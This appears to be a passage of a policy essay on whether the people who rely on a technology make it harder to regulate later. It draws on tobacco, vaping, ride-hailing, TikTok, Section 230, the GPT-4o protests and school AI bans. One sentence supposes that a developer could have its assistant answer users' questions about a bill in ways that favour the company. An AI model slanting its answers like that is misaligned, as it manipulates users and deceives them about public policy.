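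This is better evidence of a user constituency than anything the National Smokers Alliance achieved, but companies helped here too. Tobacco Tactics' *Lobby Groups* reports that the World Vapers Alliance got its start from an organisation that has taken money from the four largest international tobacco companies. Shop owners also had businesses at stake. The vapers themselves contributed a credible claim that the rule would hurt people who had done what health officials wanted.

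American policy on flavoured vapes became much looser in 2026. In May, the FDA (2026) authorised the first vapes in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. The manufacturer, Glas, requires users to verify their age with official identification and keep the device near a paired phone. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the fruit flavours did not help smokers quit significantly more than tobacco flavour did. The FDA decided that Glas did not have to show an extra benefit, because young people were unlikely to get past these controls.

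The same month, the FDA published guidelines that let companies launch some vapes and nicotine pouches before full review. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some FDA enforcement officials learned of the change only the night before. The guidelines followed months of complaints from industry lobbyists about FDA commissioner Marty Makary, who resigned that month. In November he publicly accused the White House of giving in to those lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026).

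Opponents have sued the FDA, arguing that its enforcement guidelines ignore the review that Congress required, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. But manufacturers have also won in court. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, 2026). In September the FDA promised to simplify its approval process, which has a large backlog that routinely causes the agency to miss legal deadlines, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026). Companies and their lobbyists appear to have driven most of these changes, with users playing a smaller part than in 2019.

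Menthol cigarettes remain legal under federal law. Congress exempted them when it banned other cigarette flavours in 2009, and the FDA did not propose to ban them until 2022. The FDA sent a final rule to the White House in October 2023, but after intense lobbying the Biden administration never approved it (Christensen, *Trump administration withdraws proposed menthol ban*). The second Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025, along with one to ban flavoured cigars (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, *Into the Ashtray*, 2025).

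The delay under Biden nearly matches the fourth premise of the constituency argument, that lawmakers hold back because they expect a reaction. Black smokers disproportionately use menthol cigarettes, and Black voters were important to Biden's party in the 2024 election. Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025) gives pressure from key constituencies as the likely explanation. It cites an open letter from the American Civil Liberties Union, which feared that a ban would harm Black communities.

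However, concern about policing is different from attachment to a product, and Black organisations disagreed about the ban. The NAACP, the oldest national civil rights organisation, supported it. California's experience also suggests that politicians may overestimate the political risk of such bans. After the state banned most flavoured tobacco, including menthol cigarettes, manufacturers forced a referendum in 2022, and 63 per cent of voters upheld the law.

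### Banning sales to the next generation

From 1 January 2027, Britain will permanently ban shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). The oldest people affected will turn 18 that day, so nobody who can now buy cigarettes legally will lose access to them. A limit on future AI models that left existing ones in use would work in the same way.

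A Conservative government announced the policy behind the Tobacco and Vapes Act in October 2023, but its bill lapsed when the government called an election. A Labour government reintroduced the bill, which received final approval in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). Even Nixon, the head of Philip Morris International in Britain and Ireland, called the law a step forward (2026, *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*). His company also sells products such as nicotine pouches, which the generational ban does not cover.

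Adults can still buy vapes under the Act. Ministers must consult before they use new powers to restrict flavours and packaging, so the dispute most likely to mobilise existing users will come later. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) describes the first restrictions, which took effect in October and mainly protect children.

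A generational ban, which bars tobacco sales to anyone born after a set date, spares current smokers but still reduces tax revenue. New Zealand passed one in 2022, along with plans to cut nicotine levels and close most tobacco outlets. A new government repealed the law in February 2024, before those measures took effect. Its finance minister had said that the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. A coalition partner had also demanded the repeal, and smokers had little to do with the decision.

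### Addiction, known harms and productive use

Addiction makes smokers a poor model for people who use AI. Many smokers wish they could stop, so a restriction can help them quit. Some people feel the same way about chatbots, but a programmer who finishes work in half the time has no such reason to welcome a limit. Vapers are a closer match, because many of them believe vaping has improved their lives.

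Supporters of tobacco control also had an unusually clear case. By 1964 scientists had linked one product to a fatal disease, and later research strengthened the link. The harms attributed to AI are numerous and varied, and some of the most serious have not happened. Cigarette manufacturers delayed strong federal regulation for 45 years even though the harm was known, so AI developers might find delay easier. On the other hand, no test or design change makes a cigarette safe to smoke, whereas an AI rule can often leave a useful product on sale, which gives developers less reason to resist it.

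Tobacco has no real equivalent of AI deployers, because few businesses use cigarettes to produce anything. Shops and bars earned money from smokers, and bar owners often opposed smoking bans, but a bank or hospital could ban smoking on its premises and work as before. A bank that runs its fraud checks on an AI model cannot remove the model so easily.

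## Online platforms and their users as political allies

An online platform can reach all its users through an app that many open every day, whereas tobacco companies had to recruit smokers one signature at a time. Platform users would also soon notice if a new rule made the service worse. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, argue that this connection with users gives some technology companies a distinct kind of political influence, which they call platform power.

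A company has platform power when large numbers of consumers rely on it for access to goods, services or information, and lawmakers defer to it because they fear angering those consumers. Examples include Amazon, Google and Uber. Most platforms never become important enough to their users to have this influence.

### Influence without a campaign

Political scientists usually divide business influence into two kinds. Instrumental power comes from what a company does to influence politics directly, such as lobbying and donating to campaigns. Amazon, for instance, increased its spending on American lobbying from $2.5 million to roughly $13 million in the five years to 2017. Structural power comes from the risk that companies will invest less or move elsewhere, which would reduce employment and growth. Politicians can foresee that risk, so it can influence them even when no company makes a threat.

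Platform power also depends on what politicians foresee, but here they fear losing votes rather than investment. Google and Facebook employ relatively few people for their size, and nobody expects them to stop improving their services because of a new regulation. But a legislator considering a bill that would slow next-day deliveries can guess how her constituents would react, and she may drop the idea before Amazon hears of it.

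This is the constituency argument's fourth premise in its purest form, though Culpepper and Thelen describe their article as mainly conceptual and say platform power is too recent to test systematically.

Culpepper and Thelen argue that users tend to side with the largest platforms against regulators because they both depend on the platforms and feel affection for them. Dependence alone isn't enough, since people depend on their electricity company, but few like it and most want the state to stop it from overcharging. People love Lego, on the other hand, but could manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information, while only 39 per cent wanted the government to do so. But that gap may reflect a fear of government censorship more than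 fondness for platforms.

### When users stop siding with the company

Culpepper and Thelen expect platform power to fail in two situations. In one, an event shows users that their interests conflict with the company's. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The European Union was then drafting its General Data Protection Regulation, which had attracted heavy lobbying but little public interest. Public anger at the revelations helped make the regulation considerably stronger.

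Facebook had a similar crisis in 2018, when the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. California passed a broad privacy law within months, and the final bill took only a week. Legislators moved quickly partly because of the scandal and partly to head off a stricter ballot measure.

In the other situation, people think about an issue as citizens instead of consumers. When Uber came to Denmark, taxi companies and unions accused its drivers of evading the taxes that pay for the welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos about a driver called Poul Uberman, which drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017 after parliament required all taxis to carry meters. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen adds that American unions are too weak to oppose Uber in this way,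 and that American competition law favours companies that keep prices low.

Where users vote also affects how much they can help a platform. Most of Airbnb's guests in New York live elsewhere, so they could do little when hotel unions, tenants and housing campaigners allied against the company. In Europe, Airbnb later moved its lobbying from city governments to the EU, where it could claim to speak for travellers across the continent.

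Unelected regulators should be harder to intimidate. Facebook spent $45 million in India promoting a free but limited internet service, and urged users to support it in a public consultation. The telecoms regulator complained that the company was turning the consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service in 2016. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper teaches, parliaments are less likely than unelected regulators to challenge platforms. Culpepper and Thelen doubt that public anger lasts long enough to restrain these companies, and expect courts and competition authorities to do more.

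### Uber in New York and California

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018) finds that Uber successfully disregarded American cities' existing taxi laws, and that politicians then wrote separate rules for companies like it. By then, Uber already had riders and drivers to defend it.

In July 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill to limit the growth of large ride-hailing fleets to 1 per cent a year while the city studied traffic. About 20,000 of the city's 60,000 for-hire vehicles were then Ubers, according to Fortune (2015). Uber added a feature to its app showing the delays it said the cap would cause. It also prompted riders to email the mayor and offered them free rides to protests, Quartz reports. Within days the city dropped the vote and kept only the study.

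Riders' complaints were only part of the pressure. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* describes a conventional campaign alongside the one in the app, with well-connected lobbyists, television advertisements, and automated calls to voters in key council districts. Governor Andrew Cuomo, a frequent opponent of de Blasio, also took Uber's side. Instrumental and platform power therefore worked together, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much riders would have achieved without the lobbyists.

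Three years later the city council froze new for-hire licences by 39 votes to 6, although Uber had far more riders by then. Congestion had worsened, and several taxi and hire-car drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. The change fits the argument in *The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl, 2022) that the success of regulating Uber in New York depended on how broad a coalition each side could build. But the number of cars working for Uber had roughly quadrupled during the delay, so the city was capping a much larger fleet.

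Uber continued to operate under the cap. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) finds that the company often adapted to local rules in New York, Madrid and Berlin while still challenging them. A company's warnings about how a rule would affect its service are therefore a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

In California, Uber and Lyft appealed to voters after losing in the legislature. A 2019 state law required many businesses to treat their workers as employees, with rights such as overtime pay. When a judge ordered the two companies to comply in August 2020, both threatened to suspend their services in the state. Together with several delivery companies, they put forward Proposition 22, a ballot measure that would keep their drivers as independent contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. They spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and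 promoted it inside their apps. It passed in November 2020 with about 59 per cent of the vote.

Tobacco companies failed to win over California's voters in 1994 and again in 2022. Far more Californians used ride and delivery apps than smoked, and they might have lost the service or paid more for it if Proposition 22 had failed. But because spending was so unequal, the result does not show what voters would have chosen after a more balanced campaign. The measure is also hard to undo, because the legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths majority. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

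### The 2012 blackout and TikTok's pop-up

The best-known victory for internet users came before Uber's. In 2011 Congress was considering two bills against foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music: the Stop Online Piracy Act in the House and the Protect IP Act in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to stop dealing with such sites. Film studios and record companies supported both bills, and a Senate committee had unanimously approved the Protect IP Act.

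On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia protested against two bills in Congress by replacing its articles with a black page for 24 hours and helping American readers find their representatives' contact details. Thousands of other sites joined the protest, and Google covered its logo and collected about seven million signatures on a petition. The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress for the bills and 31 against before the protest, and 65 for and 101 against a day later. Congressional leaders shelved both bills that week and never revived them.

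The bills were already in trouble before the blackout. Their sponsors had just offered to remove the most disputed provision, which would have blocked access to sites, and the White House had objected to parts of the plan. Still, the blackout seems to have turned a difficult negotiation into a complete defeat. Many users also regarded the bills as censorship, so they had reasons to oppose them both as consumers and as citizens.

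TikTok tried a similar appeal twelve years later and failed. On 5 March 2024 members of the House introduced a bill that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. TikTok showed users a notice about a "total ban", asked for their postcodes and directed them to call their representatives. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* mentions one journalist who could not dismiss the notice without calling or restarting the app, although TikTok said users could close it.

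Some congressional offices received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024), and others turned off their phones. On 7 March a House committee approved the TikTok bill by 50 votes to none. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) attributes the unusual vote partly to members' anger at the campaign. The bill became law in April as part of a larger package.

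The campaign failed partly because it resembled the danger that the bill's two sponsors were warning about. One of them, Mike Gallagher, said that the calls "almost" proved his point, because a company under Chinese influence was interfering with Congress. The callers also failed to persuade some staff, who dismissed them as pranksters or as uninformed, according to reports quoted in Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*. In 2012, by contrast, a non-profit encyclopedia led the protest, and thousands of unconnected websites took part.

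The bill's design also weakened the users' complaint. Its sponsors repeatedly pointed out that users could keep the app if ByteDance sold it. The final version gave the company until 19 January 2025, more than two months after the presidential election, so nobody would lose TikTok before voting.

### What became of the TikTok law

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down in the United States for about half a day, then returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law immediately. Trump had tried to force a sale himself in 2020, but now credited the app with helping him win young voters. He postponed enforcement several times over the following year.

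In September 2025 Trump approved a plan to transfer TikTok's American business to a joint venture. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) quotes his order, in which he said the plan would protect national security while keeping the app available to "the millions of Americans who enjoy TikTok every day". The sale closed on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, Tech Policy Press reports, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the law's limit of 20 per cent.

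According to Legis1, ByteDance also still owns the algorithm that selects users' videos, and the company licenses a copy to the joint venture. The law rules out cooperation with ByteDance on running such an algorithm, so FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of China, argues that the arrangement probably creates legal risks. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the arrangement looks much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

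The administration says the arrangement meets the law's requirements. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that officials could use the new TikTok on government devices because American investors control the joint venture and it is retraining the algorithm on American data. The opinion relies heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer. Outsiders have had little chance to check these assurances. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had criticised the original law as rushed, complained in May that the company had disclosed little about its safeguards.

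TikTok's users kept their app even though Congress passed the law they opposed. This suggests that a large user base can weaken a rule after it passes by making enforcement unpopular. But users may not have been the main reason the app survived. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) describes the deal as effectively a gift to some of Trump's friends, and a president with other motives could still have cited the app's popularity.

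### How an industry grew up around Section 230

Section 230, the most important US law for online platforms, passed in 1996, before nearly all of them existed. It says that an online service is not the publisher of what its users post. The law responded to a 1995 ruling by a New York court that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. A rival that did not moderate had escaped liability a few years earlier. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 so that services would not be punished for trying to remove offensive material.

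Google was founded two years after Section 230 became law, and Facebook eight years after. Both grew under a legal system that let companies host huge numbers of posts without checking each one first. Repealing Section 230 in 1997 would have inconvenienced a few services. Repealing it today could force platforms to screen or remove vast amounts of material, and many smaller sites could not afford the lawsuits. Because of these effects, which Pierson described as resource effects, the law's defenders now include Wikipedia, review sites and civil liberties groups as well as the largest companies.

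Both Donald Trump and Joe Biden have called for the repeal of Section 230. In December 2020 Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it didn't repeal the law, and Congress overrode him. The main change to the law came in 2018, when Congress removed its protection for some material linked to sex trafficking. The internet industry's largest trade association had opposed an early draft but accepted a narrower one, which passed the Senate by 97 votes to 2.

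Section 230 has survived partly because companies have an interest in keeping it and partly because its critics have struggled to agree on a replacement. Many Republicans complain that platforms remove too much content, while many Democrats complain that they remove too little. Congress wrote the law for a small industry and could not have known what would come to depend on it. A legal exemption for AI developers could grow in importance in the same way.

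### Rules that passed after mass adoption

Europe has shown that popular platforms can be regulated. In July 2022, when most Europeans already used the big platforms, the European Parliament approved two major laws, each with more than 500 votes in favour and fewer than 60 against. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and to undergo independent audits. The Digital Markets Act requires dominant companies to treat competitors more fairly. Apple, for example, must let iPhone users install apps from other stores.

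The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a large user base, which Culpepper and Thelen regard as a source of protection, also brings a company under the toughest rules. Neither this law nor the Digital Markets Act was meant to take a popular service away, although companies have sometimes withheld features. Apple delayed several in Europe, blamed the Digital Markets Act, and in 2025 asked the EU to repeal it. The US government has also attacked both laws as unfair to American companies, so one with few political allies in Brussels may still have its own government's support.

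Australia went further by taking accounts away from existing users. Parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media in November 2024, and the rule took effect on 10 December 2025. It covers services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. The users who lost most were too young to vote, and many of their parents wanted the limit. In one poll shortly before Parliament passed the law, 77 per cent of Australians supported it.

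An earlier Australian dispute ended better for the companies. In 2020 the government proposed making Google and Facebook pay for news, and Google used its services to lobby the public against the plan. Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week in February 2021. Parliament passed the law, but only after the government had softened it. Years later, ministers had still not formally applied it to either company.

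| Rule | What adult users could lose | Harm cited | Where the companies were based | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright bills, 2012 | Access to some websites | Piracy, mainly a loss to studios and record companies | Mostly the US | Congress dropped them |
| New York's cap on Uber, 2015 | Shorter waits as the fleet grew | Congestion | The US | The city dropped it, then passed another in 2018 |
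| Employee status for California's drivers, 2019–20 | Low fares, and perhaps the service | Drivers' poor pay and protection | California | Voters exempted the companies |
| US law on TikTok, 2024 | The app, if ByteDance refused to sell | Spying and manipulation, mostly feared | China | Passed, but the president delayed enforcement |
| EU platform laws, 2022 | A few features | Illegal content and unfair competition | Mostly the US | Passed |
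| Australia's age limit, 2024 | Little | Harm to children | Mostly the US | Passed |

How much adult users stood to lose best explains these results. The proposals that failed all threatened something many voters used, whereas the European laws left services running and the Australian one mainly affected children. Visible harm can still change the outcome, as it did in New York by 2018, but it was not needed in TikTok's case, where officials acted mostly on what China might do.

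Foreign ownership made regulation easier, but lawmakers have also restricted domestic companies, as California did with its privacy law. All six cases became famous because people fought over them in public, so they reveal little about the quiet deference that Culpepper and Thelen consider typical and may understate platform power.

### What AI assistants share with platforms

AI assistants have the features that make platform power possible. Their developers can directly reach hundreds of millions of people, many of whom use the product daily and enjoy it. Other businesses build on their models, much as sellers rely on Amazon. Users have already protested when they lost particular models. Developers also lobby and fund political campaigns. A developer could put a political notice about a bill in its app as easily as Uber did, and the assistant could answer users' questions about the bill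 in ways that favored the company.

AI assistants depend less on having other users than most platforms do. Uber gets worse when drivers leave, and TikTok would be empty without people who make videos, but an assistant can work just as well for one person as for a million. This is one more reason users can switch easily and may not defend any one developer.

AI developers also have no settled equivalent of Section 230, which protects services from liability for what other people write. An assistant composes its own answers, and both Cox and Wyden have said the law should not cover them. Developers would therefore have to obtain such protection before they could defend it.

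AI users could turn against developers in either of the situations Culpepper and Thelen describe. People tell assistants about their health, work and relationships, so a leak or misuse of those conversations could anger them even more than the Facebook scandal did. It is also easy for AI users to think as citizens rather than consumers, because someone who likes using a chatbot may still worry about how AI affects jobs or children.

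The TikTok law's approach would be harder to apply to some AI products. Congress could order a Chinese company to sell its American chatbot business, and users could keep the app under a new owner. But if the company had also published the model's weights, a sale would have no effect on the copies that people had already downloaded.

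## People who rely on AI at home and at work

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. No law was involved, but the protest is the best evidence so far of how AI users react when they lose something they rely on.

People can rely on AI in two ways. Practical dependence means someone has built their work or studies around a system and would lose time or money without it. Attachment means someone treats the system as a companion and would grieve its loss. If a safety rule replaced a popular model with a safer one of equal ability, practical users could carry on after a period of adjustment, but attached users might not accept any replacement.

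### The protest over GPT-4o

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and recorded its themes. About 13 per cent of posts showed practical dependence, such as one from a user who called the sudden loss of the model a blow to their creative business. About 27 per cent showed attachment, and some of these mourned a companion by name.

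Practical dependence and attachment often appeared together. Lai found both in 93 posts, while about 52 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Almost half the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, so a new model that did the same work equally well might not have satisfied those users.

Lai also looked at what led disappointed users to use political language. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The share was 52 per cent among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 such posts. If people react more strongly to compulsion, a legal ban could anger them more than a company's update, because they could not escape it by changing supplier.

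In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) studied 150 posts from the first 48 hours, most of them from X. Attachment was the main theme of 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, although the topic may simply have attracted different kinds of users in each language. Only eight posts were mainly about habits or effects on daily life, but Naito put each post in a single category, so a post about both work and companionship could count only once.

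Naito concludes that attachment shortens the time developers and regulators have to change a system before users make changes politically or commercially difficult, which is close to the constituency argument. The posts show that many protesters were attached to GPT-4o, but Naito stopped collecting them after two days, so they cannot show how much harder later changes became.

Both samples consist of people who chose to post. Someone who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had no reason to use a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return. The percentages therefore describe the protesters and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

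### From restoration to retirement

OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In a later account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some paying users had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company then made its newer models friendlier and let users adjust their tone.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. In a service with 800 million users, 0.1 per cent is still 800,000 people.

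Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead, although software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement for much longer than the earlier studies, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement of GPT-4o, so OpenAI gave way to the smaller wave of protest and resisted the larger one. By the second wave, OpenAI had newer models it considered good enough, it had given two weeks' notice, and most people had stopped using GPT-4o. It may also have been more determined.

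About 27,600 of the posts made a specific demand. The table shows the most common ones, and a post could make several.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for their effects | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 21% |
| Let users choose their model and refuse a switch | 20% |
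| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |

Many of these demands would limit the developer. These users would probably welcome a law requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a model, and OpenAI might well oppose it. Losing a valued system can therefore turn users against its developer, which makes them less dependable allies than the constituency argument implies.

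The demand to stop changing the model's behaviour is a bigger problem for safety rules because it includes objections to safety mechanisms. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This became one of the movement's grievances. The figure of 21 per cent is provisional because Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and had not finished checking how accurately it classified demands.

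*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times each on GPT-4o and two later models, then had an automated system score the 2,100 replies out of ten. Empathy scores were nearly identical, between 8.7 and 8.8. The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

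On this evidence, the protesters were defending a model that was worse at noticing danger but more cautious about giving advice. The test does not show that they imagined the difference in warmth. Keeman and Keeman tested the models with their own short instructions rather than through the ChatGPT app, and a reply can score well for empathy and still feel cold to someone used to another style.

Users also had more influence over OpenAI than they would have over a legislature. Many were paying customers, and the company could restore the model almost immediately. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's data posted in 38 languages, so probably few legislators had many of them as constituents. But a developer that opposed a law could add its own platform power to its users' complaints.

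### AI use and support for regulation

Surveys include people who never post about AI, so they are a better guide to users as a whole than online posts are. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries.

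Each person also compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to rule out chance.

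Trust in technology firms made no significant difference to support for regulation, but people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive than others. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't reliably turn people against regulation. However, knowing about AI is different from depending on it, and none of the proposals asked people to give up a tool they used. People with high incomes, a university-level education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. This fits the constituency argument, since many of them work in occupations where AI is especially useful.

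By contrast, an earlier survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted in mid-2023, found that people with more exposure to AI were less willing to slow its development, but no less willing to ban some of its most advanced forms (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The effect was small, and "exposure" included seeing news or stories about AI as well as using it. Trust mattered more than exposure, with support for slowing AI lower among people who trusted AI systems or the companies that make them, and higher among those who trusted the government.

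The two surveys asked about different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Someone can agree that AI needs regulation and still not want AI to slow down. AI was also much less common in 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which used a German survey of 1,506 people from the same summer, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. This suggests that opinions on regulation depend on more than experience of the technology.

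None of these surveys can show that using AI changes what people think about regulating it. People who dislike regulation may start using AI sooner, in which case their opinions came first. A third factor, such as age or occupation, may also affect both AI use and opinions about regulation. Researchers can adjust only for the factors they have measured.

An experiment could provide better evidence by assigning access to AI at random, as Oregon's lottery did with Medicaid. Researchers could recruit 3,200 people who seldom use AI and give a random half of them a free subscription for a year. Before and after that year, they would ask everyone whether the government should withdraw an AI product that fails a safety test. A study this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two groups.

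The researchers could also offer to pass on a message to each participant's legislator, since many people who object to a rule in a survey would never do anything about it. Some people without the subscription would start using AI anyway, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. A year may be too short for people to forget how they worked before, so finding no effect would not rule out one after ten years.

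### Workers and their unions

Practical dependence on AI should be strongest at work. In a Gallup survey in late 2025, about 12 per cent of American employees used AI in their job every day, and about a quarter used it at least a few times a week. Roughly half never used it. These figures measure how often people use AI, not what they would lose without it. Someone who uses it daily to tidy up emails could easily stop, while an accountant who uses it once a month might need it for a task she can no longer do by hand.

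A worker's stake in keeping AI also depends on who benefits from the time it saves. A freelance translator paid by the document can earn more, or finish earlier, if AI doubles her speed, while a salaried translator may receive twice as many documents. The freelancer has more reason to oppose a rule that takes the tool away, but she is less likely to have a union to help her, because unions mostly represent employees.

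Unions have generally pressed for more control over AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, campaigned in 2025 against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported a 2024 California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Fear of replacement explains much of this activity, but unions also want a say in how members use AI. Under the contract that ended their 2023 strike, Hollywood screenwriters may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to use it.

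A union that helps its members use AI could become less willing to support restrictions on it. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives the union a programme that depends on AI companies' money, and members with new skills to protect. The union still opposed that year's plan to block state AI laws, so the money had not turned it against regulation.

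Construction unions have a more direct stake in the industry's growth, whether or not their members use AI. Data centres provide work for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, and their unions have backed many projects against local opposition. In 2025 Google promised money for an electrical training scheme run jointly by the electricians' union and employers. A data centre needs far more workers during construction than afterwards, so construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects.

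Construction unions have little reason to fight a rule requiring testing or disclosure, because it would not affect most projects. But a limit on the computing power used to train new models, such as the one Barnett proposes, could deprive their members of years of work. The unions are also well organised and have long-standing ties to politicians in both American parties, so they may be more formidable opponents of such a limit than ChatGPT's users.

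### The school bans of September 2026

America's two largest school districts have restricted AI twice, once before pupils used it widely and once after. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so in January 2023, only weeks after its release. Both soon changed their minds, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace the technology, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

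On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year pause on pupils' use of generative AI up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The pause affects about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to Gould's *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026). On the same day, the chair of a Los Angeles school board committee confirmed at a meeting that no pupil in the district had access to generative AI. SmarterArticles' *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (2026) describes how the district had quietly switched on a web filter before term began, which surprised many parents at the meeting.

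The loudest objections in New York came from people who wanted tighter rules. In March the city told teachers to be cautious about letting pupils use AI but did not forbid it. Parents protested, and thousands signed a petition for a two-year moratorium. Before the summer break the chancellor said he was reconsidering and told principals to stop buying software. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) describes similar pressure elsewhere from parents, students and teachers. BKReader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC's New AI Ban in Schools* reports a divided response to the city's announcement.

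This sequence contradicts the constituency argument's fifth premise, that the same rule does worse after deployment than before. The early bans ended within months. The later bans came after three years of growing use, when experience had created more demand for restriction than resistance to it, and they covered far more than one chatbot.

New York let many of the people most likely to defend AI keep using it. Teachers can still use it to plan lessons and translate. High-school students keep limited access, and pupils with disabilities and those learning English can still use assistive technology. The children who lost access cannot vote, and many can presumably still use a chatbot at home. The districts were also deciding how to run their own schools, which is easier than passing a law that binds developers.

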